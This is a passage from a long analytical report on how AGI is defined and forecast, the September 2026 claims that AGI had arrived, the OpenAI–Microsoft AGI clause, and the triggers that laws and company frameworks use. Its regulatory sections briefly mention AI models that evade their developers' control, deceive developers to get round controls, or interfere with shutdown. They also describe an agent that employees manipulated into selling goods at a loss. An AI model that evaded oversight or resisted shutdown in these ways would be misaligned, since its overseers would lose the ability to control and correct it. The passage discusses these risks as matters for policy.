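A higher threshold adds little time only if the same fast trend continues until systems reach it. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, thinks uplift could slow if systems become brilliant programmers before they become trustworthy ones. If uplift took five years to double after reaching 20, raising the requirement to 40 would delay the forecast date by more than five years instead of five months. A definition that includes physical work may also depend on a separate trend in robotics.

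### How forecasts for 2030 and 2045 can both be right

Adoption is usually slower than progress in the laboratory, so a definition that requires adoption can move the forecast date much further. In an invented but plausible case, the researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and the economist who predicts no major labour impact until 2045 can both be right.

Suppose that a company builds an AGI in 2030, and that by 2032 AI of this kind does 1 percent of the work it is capable of. Adoption then follows an S-curve in which the ratio of AI's share of that work to people's share doubles every two years. The ratio starts at 1 to 99 and reaches 1 to 1, when AI does half the work, after about 6.6 doublings, or 13 years.

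| Year | Share of the work done by AI |
|---|---|
| 2032 | 1% |
| 2035 | 3% |
| 2039 | 10% |
| 2045 | 50% |

In 2035, people might look at the 3 percent figure and dismiss the researcher's forecast, even though it had come true in 2030. The economist's forecast holds if "major impact" means half the work. If it means a tenth, the impact comes six years earlier, in 2039.

As with coding uplift, a higher threshold requires more doublings. Each doubling takes five months on one trend and two years on the other. If the odds of adoption doubled every six months, AI would do half the work by 2035 and the economist's forecast would be off by a decade. The remaining disagreement is therefore about the speed of adoption, and the evidence comes from the history of electricity and the early spread of AI. The researcher survey can't settle it, because both of its questions excluded adoption.

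Predicting test scores well doesn't settle the forecast date either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later. Both groups predicted the AI results of 2025 about equally well, and the small advantage of those with longer timelines could easily have been chance. Two people can apparently agree on what next year's models will score and still disagree by decades about when high-level machine intelligence will arrive.

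### Conditions that headlines leave out

The AI Futures Project's dates are for a scenario in which AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Until August 2026, the group hadn't made this clear, even internally. Its supplementary material implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns from causes such as government intervention, but some of the forecasters were explicitly assuming no slowdowns.

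Such a condition can change a date even if nobody learns anything new about the technology. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60 percent chance by 2030 if nobody slows AI down and 20 percent if governments do, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 40 percent. The overall chance is

0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.44

The median forecast falls before 2030 with the condition and after 2030 without it, so a newspaper could report either date from the same interview.

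A conditional forecast is also harder to check. Lifland and colleagues published their November forecast partly to argue for a pause or a substantial slowdown. If governments agreed to one and no Superhuman AI Researcher appeared in 2027, that wouldn't show the forecast was wrong, because its condition wouldn't have been met. We would have to judge it by other signs, such as how quickly uplift had been growing before the slowdown.

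A forecast can also depend on whether it comes from a model or from the person using it. In August, Halstead's version of the model gave a 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. He thought this was too confident because the model might have left something out, so he lowered his own forecast to 60 and 80 percent by the same dates.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

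Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on risks to humanity's future, argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that everyone should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones, with a substantial chance that transformative AI arrives within a few years and a substantial chance that it takes several decades.

Ord gives two reasons against making a narrow forecast. First, well-informed people disagree widely, and a narrow forecast requires great confidence that most of them are wrong. Second, many of these people's own forecasts are broad. When Ord wrote in 2026, for example, Kokotajlo's single most likely year for top-expert-dominating AI was 2028, but he gave only a 27 percent chance of it arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 percent range ran from 2027 to beyond 2050.

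"Four years" would have been a poor summary of that forecast. Ord thinks most people would take it to mean three to five years, and wouldn't guess that Kokotajlo saw a 10 percent chance of arrival within one year and a 10 percent chance of a wait of more than 25. When the named year passes without incident, they may also decide the forecaster was a crank. Adamczewski similarly recommends that summaries of the survey give the years for 20 and 80 percent, and leave out the median if there isn't room for all three.

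Ord's median is 2038, with an 80 percent range from 3 to 100 years away. He is forecasting AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. This milestone is closer to the transformative level than Kokotajlo's, which may explain part of the eight-year difference between their medians.

This also weakens his first reason, because the people whose disagreement he cites are predicting different things, from AI that is "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to the full automation of remote work. If some of the spread comes from definitions, pooling these dates produces a forecast that is too broad for any single event. But definitions can't explain all of the spread. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, all forecast when AI could replace 99 percent of fully remote jobs, and their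 medians were still very different.

A broad forecast should also narrow as evidence arrives. Earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo's distribution implied a 28 percent chance of top-expert-dominating AI during the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029. By November, he and his colleagues each gave it at least a 35 percent chance of arriving before 2028. Anyone who had planned only for his 2030 median would have had to start again, while someone who had taken the earlier dates in his forecast seriously would already have been preparing.

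Ord argues that a minister can't just choose the most convenient date in the range, as a mayor told that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't. Waiting for certainty doesn't work either, because it will probably come too late for anything but crude emergency measures. Ord thinks governments should hedge more against an early arrival, but he also defends work that is slow to produce results, such as founding a research field or training students. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and that the chance of transformative AI in that time is only about 1 in 5, so he now thinks he was too quick to decide that it was too late to write another one.

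## The dispute over whether AGI has already arrived

In September 2026, two industry leaders said AGI was already here. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by welcoming reporters to the "AGI era". Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. Neither named a test that the model had passed.

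### What Brockman and Huang claimed

Brockman was the more cautious of the two. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met their own definition. He also said AGI had come in bits and pieces instead of the one big moment he had once predicted (Forlini, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, 2026). In an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and thought one of three models would cross most people's threshold: the previous one, Astra or the next one.

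Journalists disagreed about which definition of AGI OpenAI uses. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) gives the definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans. Forlini mentions an older definition, under which a system does all economically valuable work at least as well as people. The company's charter says "most" such work, so a system that outperformed people at 60 percent of it could meet the charter's definition but fall far short of Forlini's.

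Huang made the bolder claim, about a model his company had not built. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, the birthplace of AGI. Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre there. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia supplied the chips, had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, and expected to sell many more chips. These interests are a good reason to ask for evidence, though they don't make Huang wrong. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he had also said in March that AGI had already been achieved. If he was right then, AGI did not first arrive with Astra in September.

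Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry's claims, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports.

### How Astra compares with published tests

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, tried to supply the missing evidence. A week after the launch, its paper *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) checked Astra against tests that researchers had proposed over several decades, and found that none of the tests is generally accepted. Some are practical. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, proposed that a machine walk into an average American home and make coffee. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson wanted to measure the share of ordinary human jobs that machines could do acceptably.

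Astra's results were uneven. It scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, but only 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model in unfamiliar environments without telling it the goal, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, which runs the test, cautions that even a near-perfect score doesn't prove a system is AGI.

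The AGI Society had little data for other tests. For Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, it had only results from earlier GPT models. It also warned against crediting one model with another's work. OpenAI had just announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model found the proof, and Astra put it into a form that a computer could check. A company's systems can therefore do everything a definition requires between them, even if no single system does it all.

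The researchers Musser interviewed for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* in *Scientific American* disagreed mostly because they defined AGI differently. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks it arrived years ago. He distinguishes generality from skill, so a pocket calculator can be superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models could be general even though they were barely articulate. In 2023 he and Peter Norvig argued that AGI was already here because such models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

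Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness thinks today's systems are still not general enough. He believes a truly intelligent system would need to read far less than a person does, and would learn and reason better. Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, used Astra and found that it did only what he could do himself, though faster, and lacked a creative spark. The speed and skill he describes are compatible with human-level ability, so his case against calling it AGI rests on its lack of creativity.

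The answers in the table are judgements based on this evidence.

| What "AGI" means | Does Astra qualify? |
|---|---|
| A model that can attempt an open-ended range of tasks, including ones it was not directly trained for | Yes, and so did models in 2023 |
| A highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Probably not; in October, OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the company's research tasks that take people two to four hours |
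| A system that matches every human cognitive ability | Almost certainly not |
| A system that learns better than people do from less material | No |
| A machine that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen | Not by itself, because it has no body |

### Telling a verbal dispute from a real one

People can agree on every row of that table and still argue about whether AGI is here. The psychologist William James described a similar argument about whether a man goes round a squirrel if he walks round a tree while the squirrel moves round the trunk to keep the tree between them. He does if "going round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it and behind it, because the squirrel always faces him. Once people separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

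In "Verbal Disputes" (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because people disagree about what a word means. He proposes a test for this, which works as follows for AGI:

1. Ban the word "AGI", along with close substitutes such as "human-level AI".
2. Ask each speaker to restate their claim without it.
3. Ask everyone whether they accept each of the restated claims.
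4. If they still disagree about a claim that was part of the original argument, the dispute is at least partly real. If they don't, it was probably verbal.

Suppose a programmer says AGI is here, meaning a capable tool; a recruiter says it will come in 2029, meaning a human-level worker; and an economist says 2065, meaning a transformed economy. Once they have restated the claims, they might answer as follows.

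| Claim without the word "AGI" | Programmer | Recruiter | Economist |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model does expert-level work on request in many fields | Already true | Already true | Already true |
| One system can do almost any office job as well as a skilled employee | 2029 | 2029 | 2030 |
| AI has changed the economy as much as the industrial revolution did | 2033 | 2040 | 2065 |

The programmer and the economist agree completely about today's models and almost completely about when AI will match a skilled employee. But their forecasts for the economy are 32 years apart, and no definition of AGI will remove that difference. It did not come up in their original argument about AGI because the programmer had never mentioned the economy.

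The restated claims can lead to new verbal disputes. If the recruiter thinks "almost any office job" includes managing people and the programmer doesn't, they need to ban that phrase too. Chalmers accepts that speakers may eventually run out of simpler words, and then they can't use the test to tell whether they really disagree. This could easily happen with someone who uses "AGI" to mean a conscious machine.

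By this test, some of the September argument looks like a dispute about words. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. Brockman's remarks don't contradict this, so both men could be right.

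Goertzel's complaint is different, because people can disagree about whether Astra has original ideas without mentioning AGI. Less than three weeks after his comments appeared, OpenAI published its 722 mathematical manuscripts, which are strong evidence that AI can be original in mathematics, though they came from a model other than Astra. The test can't be applied to Huang's claim until he says what he meant.

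### The disagreements that remain

In their RAND study, Sarma and colleagues conclude that differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement among forecasters about AGI. They attribute the rest to differing views on the limits of current methods, how fast AI will spread through the economy, and how fast it will improve once it reaches human level. Even people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

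Optimists about current methods point out that models have kept improving predictably as developers used more computing power and data, and they see no particular reason for this to stop. Sceptics such as Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argue that language models lack an internal model of the world and the ability to plan. Sceptics can also cite an estimate that developers will use up the stock of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032.

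Sarma and colleagues say that better scores on familiar tests won't settle the dispute, because both sides expect them. They want to know whether the next, much larger models can handle tasks that are new to them. Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence of this kind, and its improvement on the 7.8 percent scored by OpenAI's previous best model favours the optimists. But learning the rules of a small artificial world is much easier than learning a job, where the goals change and other people get in the way.

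The disagreement about how fast AI will spread is harder to settle with early evidence, because both sides can explain why people adopted chatbots quickly while national productivity barely moved. Asking users whether AI helps them isn't enough either. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers were 19 percent slower with AI tools but believed they had been 20 percent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge how much the tools help.

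People arguing about self-improvement, or "takeoff", also use the term "slow takeoff" in two ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses it to mean that AI takes decades or centuries to go from human level to superintelligence. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, uses it to mean that the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. If AI became superintelligent within months of reaching human level but the economy took longer to speed up, Christiano could call the takeoff slow, but Bostrom would not.

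Even without the word "takeoff", there would still be a factual question about whether AI research will keep speeding up as AI does more of it. METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which makes further acceleration more likely but doesn't rule out the bottlenecks that sceptics expect.

### Why the definitions came apart

Toner thinks "AGI" was a useful term when AI was far from meeting any definition of it. She compares the concept to a fuzzy cloud, which is easy to point at from a distance. Today's AI is inside the cloud, beyond some people's definitions and well short of others', so the choice of definition matters much more than it used to.

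Jaggedness makes the problem worse. If AI had progressed smoothly from mouse level to chimpanzee level to human level, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Suppose instead that AI reaches human level in ten abilities one after another, at equal intervals. It meets a definition that requires most of them at the sixth ability, and one that requires all of them at the tenth, four intervals later. If the interval is three months, the gap is a year and it hardly matters which definition a speaker means, but if the interval is three years, the gap is 12 years.

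Toner would prefer that people name the milestone they care about, such as AI that fully automates AI research, learns as flexibly as people, or can maintain itself without them. As a term for the general direction of AI development, she suggests "superintelligence", which is still far enough from today's systems that its vagueness doesn't matter much. That term may not stay useful for long, since Agüera y Arcas says that many people already use "AGI" to mean superintelligence.

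Hendrycks and his colleagues tried to save the term with the score on which GPT-5 reached 57 percent in 2025, up from 27 percent for GPT-4. The ten areas it covers come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a well-tested model of human abilities, and 100 percent is human level. GPT-5 was close to human level in knowledge, reading, writing and mathematics, but far below it in speed, memory, vision and hearing, according to Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*

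With a score, people can see which abilities are missing and could check a claim like Huang's. But Todd doubts that even 100 percent would be enough, because some important abilities are hard to test. A score would also end the argument only if people accepted it. Forrester complains that Marcus, who helped develop this definition, turned in September to a list of ten tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Forrester thinks several of these tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI.

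Researchers also cannot decide by measurement alone which abilities an AGI score should include. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that every definition of AGI depends on what somebody considers valuable. For instance, OpenAI's charter gives special weight to paid work, and DeepMind's levels leave out physical tasks. The paper compares intelligence to health, since calling a person healthy both describes and praises them. It argues that people disagree about AGI partly because they disagree about which machines are worth building.

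Chalmers's test can reveal this kind of disagreement. Someone who prefers the coffee test and someone who prefers a test of office work may agree on everything Astra can do. If they still disagree after they stop using the word "AGI", their disagreement may be over whether a laboratory should spend its next billion dollars on robots or on software that reads contracts.

### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

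Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that AGI is not a milestone under any definition. They contrast it with the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the first bomb had worked, and the weapon changed the war almost immediately. They expect that people won't be able to tell when AGI has arrived, and that its economic effects will come only as the rest of society adopts it. A company's announcement of AGI would therefore give businesses and governments no reason to act differently.

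Narayanan and Kapoor also think that the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter describes the state of the world more than a property of a machine. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients. If people refuse, as Narayanan and Kapoor think they should, AI can't do the whole job however capable it is, and no laboratory test of the model would reveal this.

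The events of September mostly fit their view. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that investors shrugged off Huang's announcement. However, they may have disbelieved him or already expected the news. OpenAI did restrict Astra, but because of its cybersecurity capabilities. It was the first model to reach the "critical" level in the company's safety framework, meaning it could potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI would have had the same reason to restrict it if nobody had called it AGI.

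Todd, who writes about AI and careers, gives the best argument for keeping a human-level milestone. An AI with narrower abilities than a person's makes workers more productive, but one that can do almost everything a person can is more like a new worker. He worries that people who hear that AGI is already here will see that little has changed and conclude that AGI was never a big deal. Some of the weaknesses he listed in early 2026, such as trouble with simple web navigation, have shrunk since, but his argument for the milestone doesn't depend on them.

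A threshold can be vague and still matter. Nobody can name the day on which a child becomes able to live alone, but parents who ignored the difference between a six-year-old and a twenty-year-old would make terrible mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people learned very little from the announcement about what to do next, but there may still be an important change to watch for. They accept that self-improving AI could bring an abrupt change, and they want early warning of it, but they point out that a system could meet a definition of AGI without being close to that point, or the reverse.

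### The AGI clause

For almost seven years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a financial reason to care what "AGI" meant. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft. Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was too vague for a contract worth billions, so the companies later changed how they would decide whether AGI had arrived.

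| Date | How the companies would decide that AGI had arrived | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | No detailed public test | Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology |
| 2023, as reported in 2024 | OpenAI has systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an independent panel of experts confirms it | Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue, and its access to research methods |
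| April 2026 | No test in the announced terms | Nothing in the announced terms |

The $100 billion definition replaced a scientific question with a commercial one, and it didn't measure intelligence because earnings also depend on competition. A much weaker system with no competitors might earn that much even if a brilliant one whose competitors drove prices down never did. The companies would also have had to agree on how much a system could earn, which is much harder to establish than how much it had already earned.

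Under the 2025 terms, Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel confirmed AGI (OpenAI, 2025). If that share had been 10% of $40 billion in annual revenue, confirmation a year earlier would have saved OpenAI $4 billion. OpenAI therefore had a reason to prefer a definition of AGI that was easy to meet, while Microsoft had a reason to prefer a stricter one. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 even if AGI arrived sooner.

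The companies removed the incentive on 27 April 2026. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, and the payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement doesn't mention AGI, and Willison concludes from the wording that the clause no longer applies.

Amazon's deal with OpenAI may contain a similar condition. GeekWire reports that an undisclosed milestone could require Amazon to invest another $35 billion in OpenAI. Some journalists have guessed that the milestone is AGI, but that part is redacted in the public version of the filing. Microsoft's clause had apparently been gone for four months when Brockman said that OpenAI had reached AGI, so his opinion no longer put any of its payments at risk.

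## What laws can use as a trigger at each level

Governments can regulate AI without settling what AGI means, but a rule needs a trigger, which is a measurable condition that activates a legal duty or a company safeguard. Without one, developers can't tell whether the rule applies to them.

In 2026, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to its Mythos model. It seems to have worried that the model's hacking abilities would reach the wrong people, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both new customers and the government. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that the White House had no specific authority to block a model and no concrete threshold for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but that would have damaged its relationship with the government. Another company with a similar model could not have known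 whether it would get the same request.

### Four kinds of trigger

Most triggers in laws and proposals measure one of four things.

| Trigger | What it measures | What it misses | How a company can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The calculation that went into a model | Small, efficient models, and abilities that come from better software after training | Stop just below the threshold, or train a small model on a large one's answers |
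| Tested dangerous abilities | What a model can do in a test, such as finding flaws in software | Abilities that nobody tested, or that appear only with better tools | Test with weak prompts and poor tools |
| Autonomy or permissions | What a system may do without approval | Criminals who use a tool, and permissions that users add later | Employ somebody to approve every action without reading it |
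| Observed effects | Changes that have already happened, such as job losses | Anything that hasn't happened yet | Blame another cause, or avoid looking for incidents |

Ability tests are a suitable trigger for powerful tools, permissions for autonomous agents, and effects for transformative AI. Training compute doesn't correspond to any of the levels, but it is an easy way to decide which developers to examine. Developers can estimate it before training starts, so a law that uses it can apply before a dangerous model exists.

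The drawback of a compute threshold is that the same amount of calculation achieves more every year. Genewein and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given task about threefold a year. If so, the compute needed after t years to match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today is

10^26 / 3^t

This falls to 10^25 in just over two years and to 10^24 in just over four. A legislature could keep lowering the threshold, but computing power is also getting cheaper, so the law would cover more and more developers whose models were far behind the best.

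Tests measure abilities more directly, but models improve between tests. METR's time horizons double every 3.6 months, so a company that tests every six months could see a 3.2-fold increase from one test to the next. If an eight-hour horizon were the dangerous level, the trigger would have to be about two and a half hours. A trigger at eight hours could come months too late, though a developer may object that the lower one restricts a model that everyone agrees is still safe.

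Permissions are easy to look up but hard to define in law. Osmond and Jego compared 11 regulatory and policy frameworks and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI. The European Data Protection Supervisor's description applies the term only to systems that coordinate several smaller agents, so a company could avoid the label by giving one agent all the work. Osmond and Jego would rather have regulators look at the engineering decisions that let a system act, such as its access to other software and the sandbox around it.

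A legal definition also has to specify which part of the work is autonomous. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "goal autonomy", which only the human user has, from "solution autonomy", the freedom to choose how to reach the goal. A law that covered only systems with goals of their own would exclude nearly every agent in use.

Autonomy works better as a trigger when a law covers only one field. Reed and colleagues mention the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which sets up certification for self-driving vehicles and their operators and includes what is effectively a driving test. An examiner knows what a car is supposed to do, but nobody can write a single test for an agent whose tasks might range from booking travel to editing a database.

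Some welfare programmes already use effects as triggers. In the United States, people who have used up their ordinary unemployment benefits can receive extra weeks if unemployment in their state rises above a set level, and nobody has to prove why the jobs disappeared. A programme only for people who lost their jobs to AI would require proof of the cause, and an employer that had replaced a department with software might blame falling sales instead.

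Many rules add a company-size test to one of these triggers. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a proposal for a federal law, would use annual spending on AI research to decide who must disclose safety plans, and the number of monthly users to decide who must explain how their models are meant to behave. Such tests spare small companies the paperwork, but they can miss a dangerous model at a small company.

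### The EU's two sets of rules

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for the systems that people build with them. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of compute poses "systemic risk", meaning its advanced abilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The European Commission can also give models below the threshold this label, based on factors such as their abilities, autonomy, access to software and number of business users. The rules for models have applied since August 2025.

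A voluntary code of practice explains how providers of such models can comply. Providers may comply in another way, but those that follow the code are presumed to have met the corresponding requirements. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), every provider that follows the code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must test the model with software and tools around it, as it would be used in an agent, and not only on single questions.

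Compute determines which providers must test their models. The provider then uses the results to help decide whether the risk is acceptable. It also uses risk tiers linked to the model's abilities, with a safety margin in case the tests missed something or the model improves. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must restrict the model or hold it back, add safeguards and assess it again.

The Act's rules for systems depend mostly on intended use. A system is "high-risk" if it is a product covered by certain EU laws, or a safety component of one. It is also high-risk if its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, which include education and the administration of justice. Most of the Act's duties for systems apply only to high-risk ones. In June 2026, the EU postponed these duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

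### Why agents fit the EU's risk classes badly

An office agent might order printer paper one day and rank job applicants the next, using the same model, software and permissions. Of the two tasks, only recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses. The provider may not have known when it sold the agent that anyone would ask it to rank applicants.

Gardhouse and colleagues found that it was unsettled whether a provider could avoid the high-risk class just by describing a harmless purpose. Draft guidelines from May 2026 would make that harder by treating a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer wouldn't be enough if those documents showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. The class would still depend on what people use the agent for, not on how much it may do by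 itself, so an agent with access to a company's bank account could stay outside the class as long as nobody used it in a listed area.

Responsibility is also hard to assign. One company may train the model, another build the agent and a third give it access to customer records. The first knows the model's weaknesses, but only the third knows what the agent can reach. Under a June 2026 amendment, a company that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must help it comply by supplying documents and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use.

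The required tests don't suit agents well either. High-risk systems must be accurate, consistent and robust. A program that recognises tumours can be right or wrong about each scan. But Gardhouse and colleagues describe an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, which must balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, with no single correct answer. They think robustness comes closest to what matters for agents, but making an agent robust is difficult.

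An accuracy score can miss the kind of failure seen in an experiment at Anthropic. A Claude agent running an office vending machine found suppliers and managed the stock competently, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version improved in Anthropic's offices, then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. Running a vending machine isn't on the list of high-risk uses, and perhaps it shouldn't be. An agent that is just as easy to exploit but manages something more valuable is a harder case.

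### California, New York and the companies

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since 2026, is mainly a transparency law. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, but its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish how they manage "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The definition includes harm from a model evading the control of its developer or user.

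The law also has a trigger based on effects. Developers must report critical safety incidents, including loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. By my reading, the four Claude incidents of 2026 would probably not have qualified.

They injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, so regulators who relied on this trigger alone would have missed the best warning of the year.

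New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act was set to take effect on 1 January 2027, and it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 counted a model acting autonomously without a user's request as a safety incident.

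Even laws this light have met opposition. Transformer's *The White House's risky war on the Utah AI bill* describes a Utah bill that mostly copied SB 53 and added plans for protecting children. The White House said it was "categorically opposed" to the bill.

The leading companies' own frameworks rely mainly on ability tests. OpenAI's April 2025 framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model rated "high" needs safeguards before release, and one rated "critical" needs them during development as well. GPT-6 Astra's "critical" rating for cybersecurity is the clearest case so far of such a trigger restricting a product.

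| Rule | Main trigger | Does it name loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models | Compute, or designation by the Commission | Only in the preamble, which mentions problems of control and models that copy themselves |
| EU code of practice | The same models, then tested abilities | Yes, as one of four risks that every provider must assess |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Intended use | No, though it requires human oversight |
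| California's SB 53 | Compute and revenue, with incidents for reporting | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Compute and company size, with incidents for reporting | The June 2025 version covered models that act without a user's request |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Tested abilities, including the automation of AI research | It covers the risk through its assessments of misalignment |
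| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Tested abilities | Not as a tracked category, though self-improvement is closely related |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Tested abilities | Yes, through models that might interfere with people's ability to direct or shut them down |

A company can rewrite its own framework, which is one reason to put the duties in law. But a legal duty to publish a framework doesn't guarantee that the company will use it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for SB 53 alongside its own policy. He takes this as a sign that companies will write one document for the law and another "for real". He also doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game.

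### Keeping AI a tool

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he wants the law to stop AI from moving beyond tools and argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A protein-folding model is highly intelligent in only one field, and a chatbot can be general and intelligent but do little by itself. His proposed rules get stricter as a system combines more of the three.

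| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three | No requirements | No requirements |
| Strong in one | No requirements | Depends on the risk and the use |
| Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A much stricter safety case, including proof that people can control the system and switch it off |
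| Also above a compute cap | Banned | Banned |

The cap is 10^27 FLOP for training or 10^20 FLOP per second for running the model, and it would stay until countries agreed to lift it. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is below an agreed level.

This scheme follows the distinction between tools and agents more closely than any law in force. Its biggest practical problem is that autonomy is the easiest of the three properties to add. A developer could register a model as strong only in generality and intelligence, and a customer could then connect it to a browser and a bank account in an afternoon. The authority would have to either regulate the customer too or treat every capable general model as a potential agent, which would put today's chatbots in one of the strictest tiers. Companies also have strong economic reasons to let their systems act autonomously.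 The tiers would also do little about a government that used AI purely as a tool to watch its citizens.

### Resilience without a rule for AGI

Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider AGI a milestone, so they see no reason to make it a legal trigger. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, the ability of society to withstand harm and recover from it. Much of this work is done outside the model. When a model is asked to write a polite email to a colleague, the request doesn't show whether the sender is a fraudster, but the recipient's email filter can check the links and the address. Better filters also stop fraudulent emails that people write themselves.

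They oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, partly because a flaw in one widely used model could then affect everyone. Their approach still needs information, so they support incident reporting and whistleblower protection. These measures are useful whether AI develops quickly or slowly.

Resilience is much less reassuring where the first failure could be catastrophic or permanent. A bank can tighten its checks after a fraud, but a country has to prepare for an engineered virus before the first outbreak. Better ventilation in public buildings, for example, would take years to install even if everyone agreed to pay for it. After a strict loss of control, nobody would be in a position to learn from the failure. People who think such events are realistic within a few years will want limits on the models as well.

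### Amodei's speed limit

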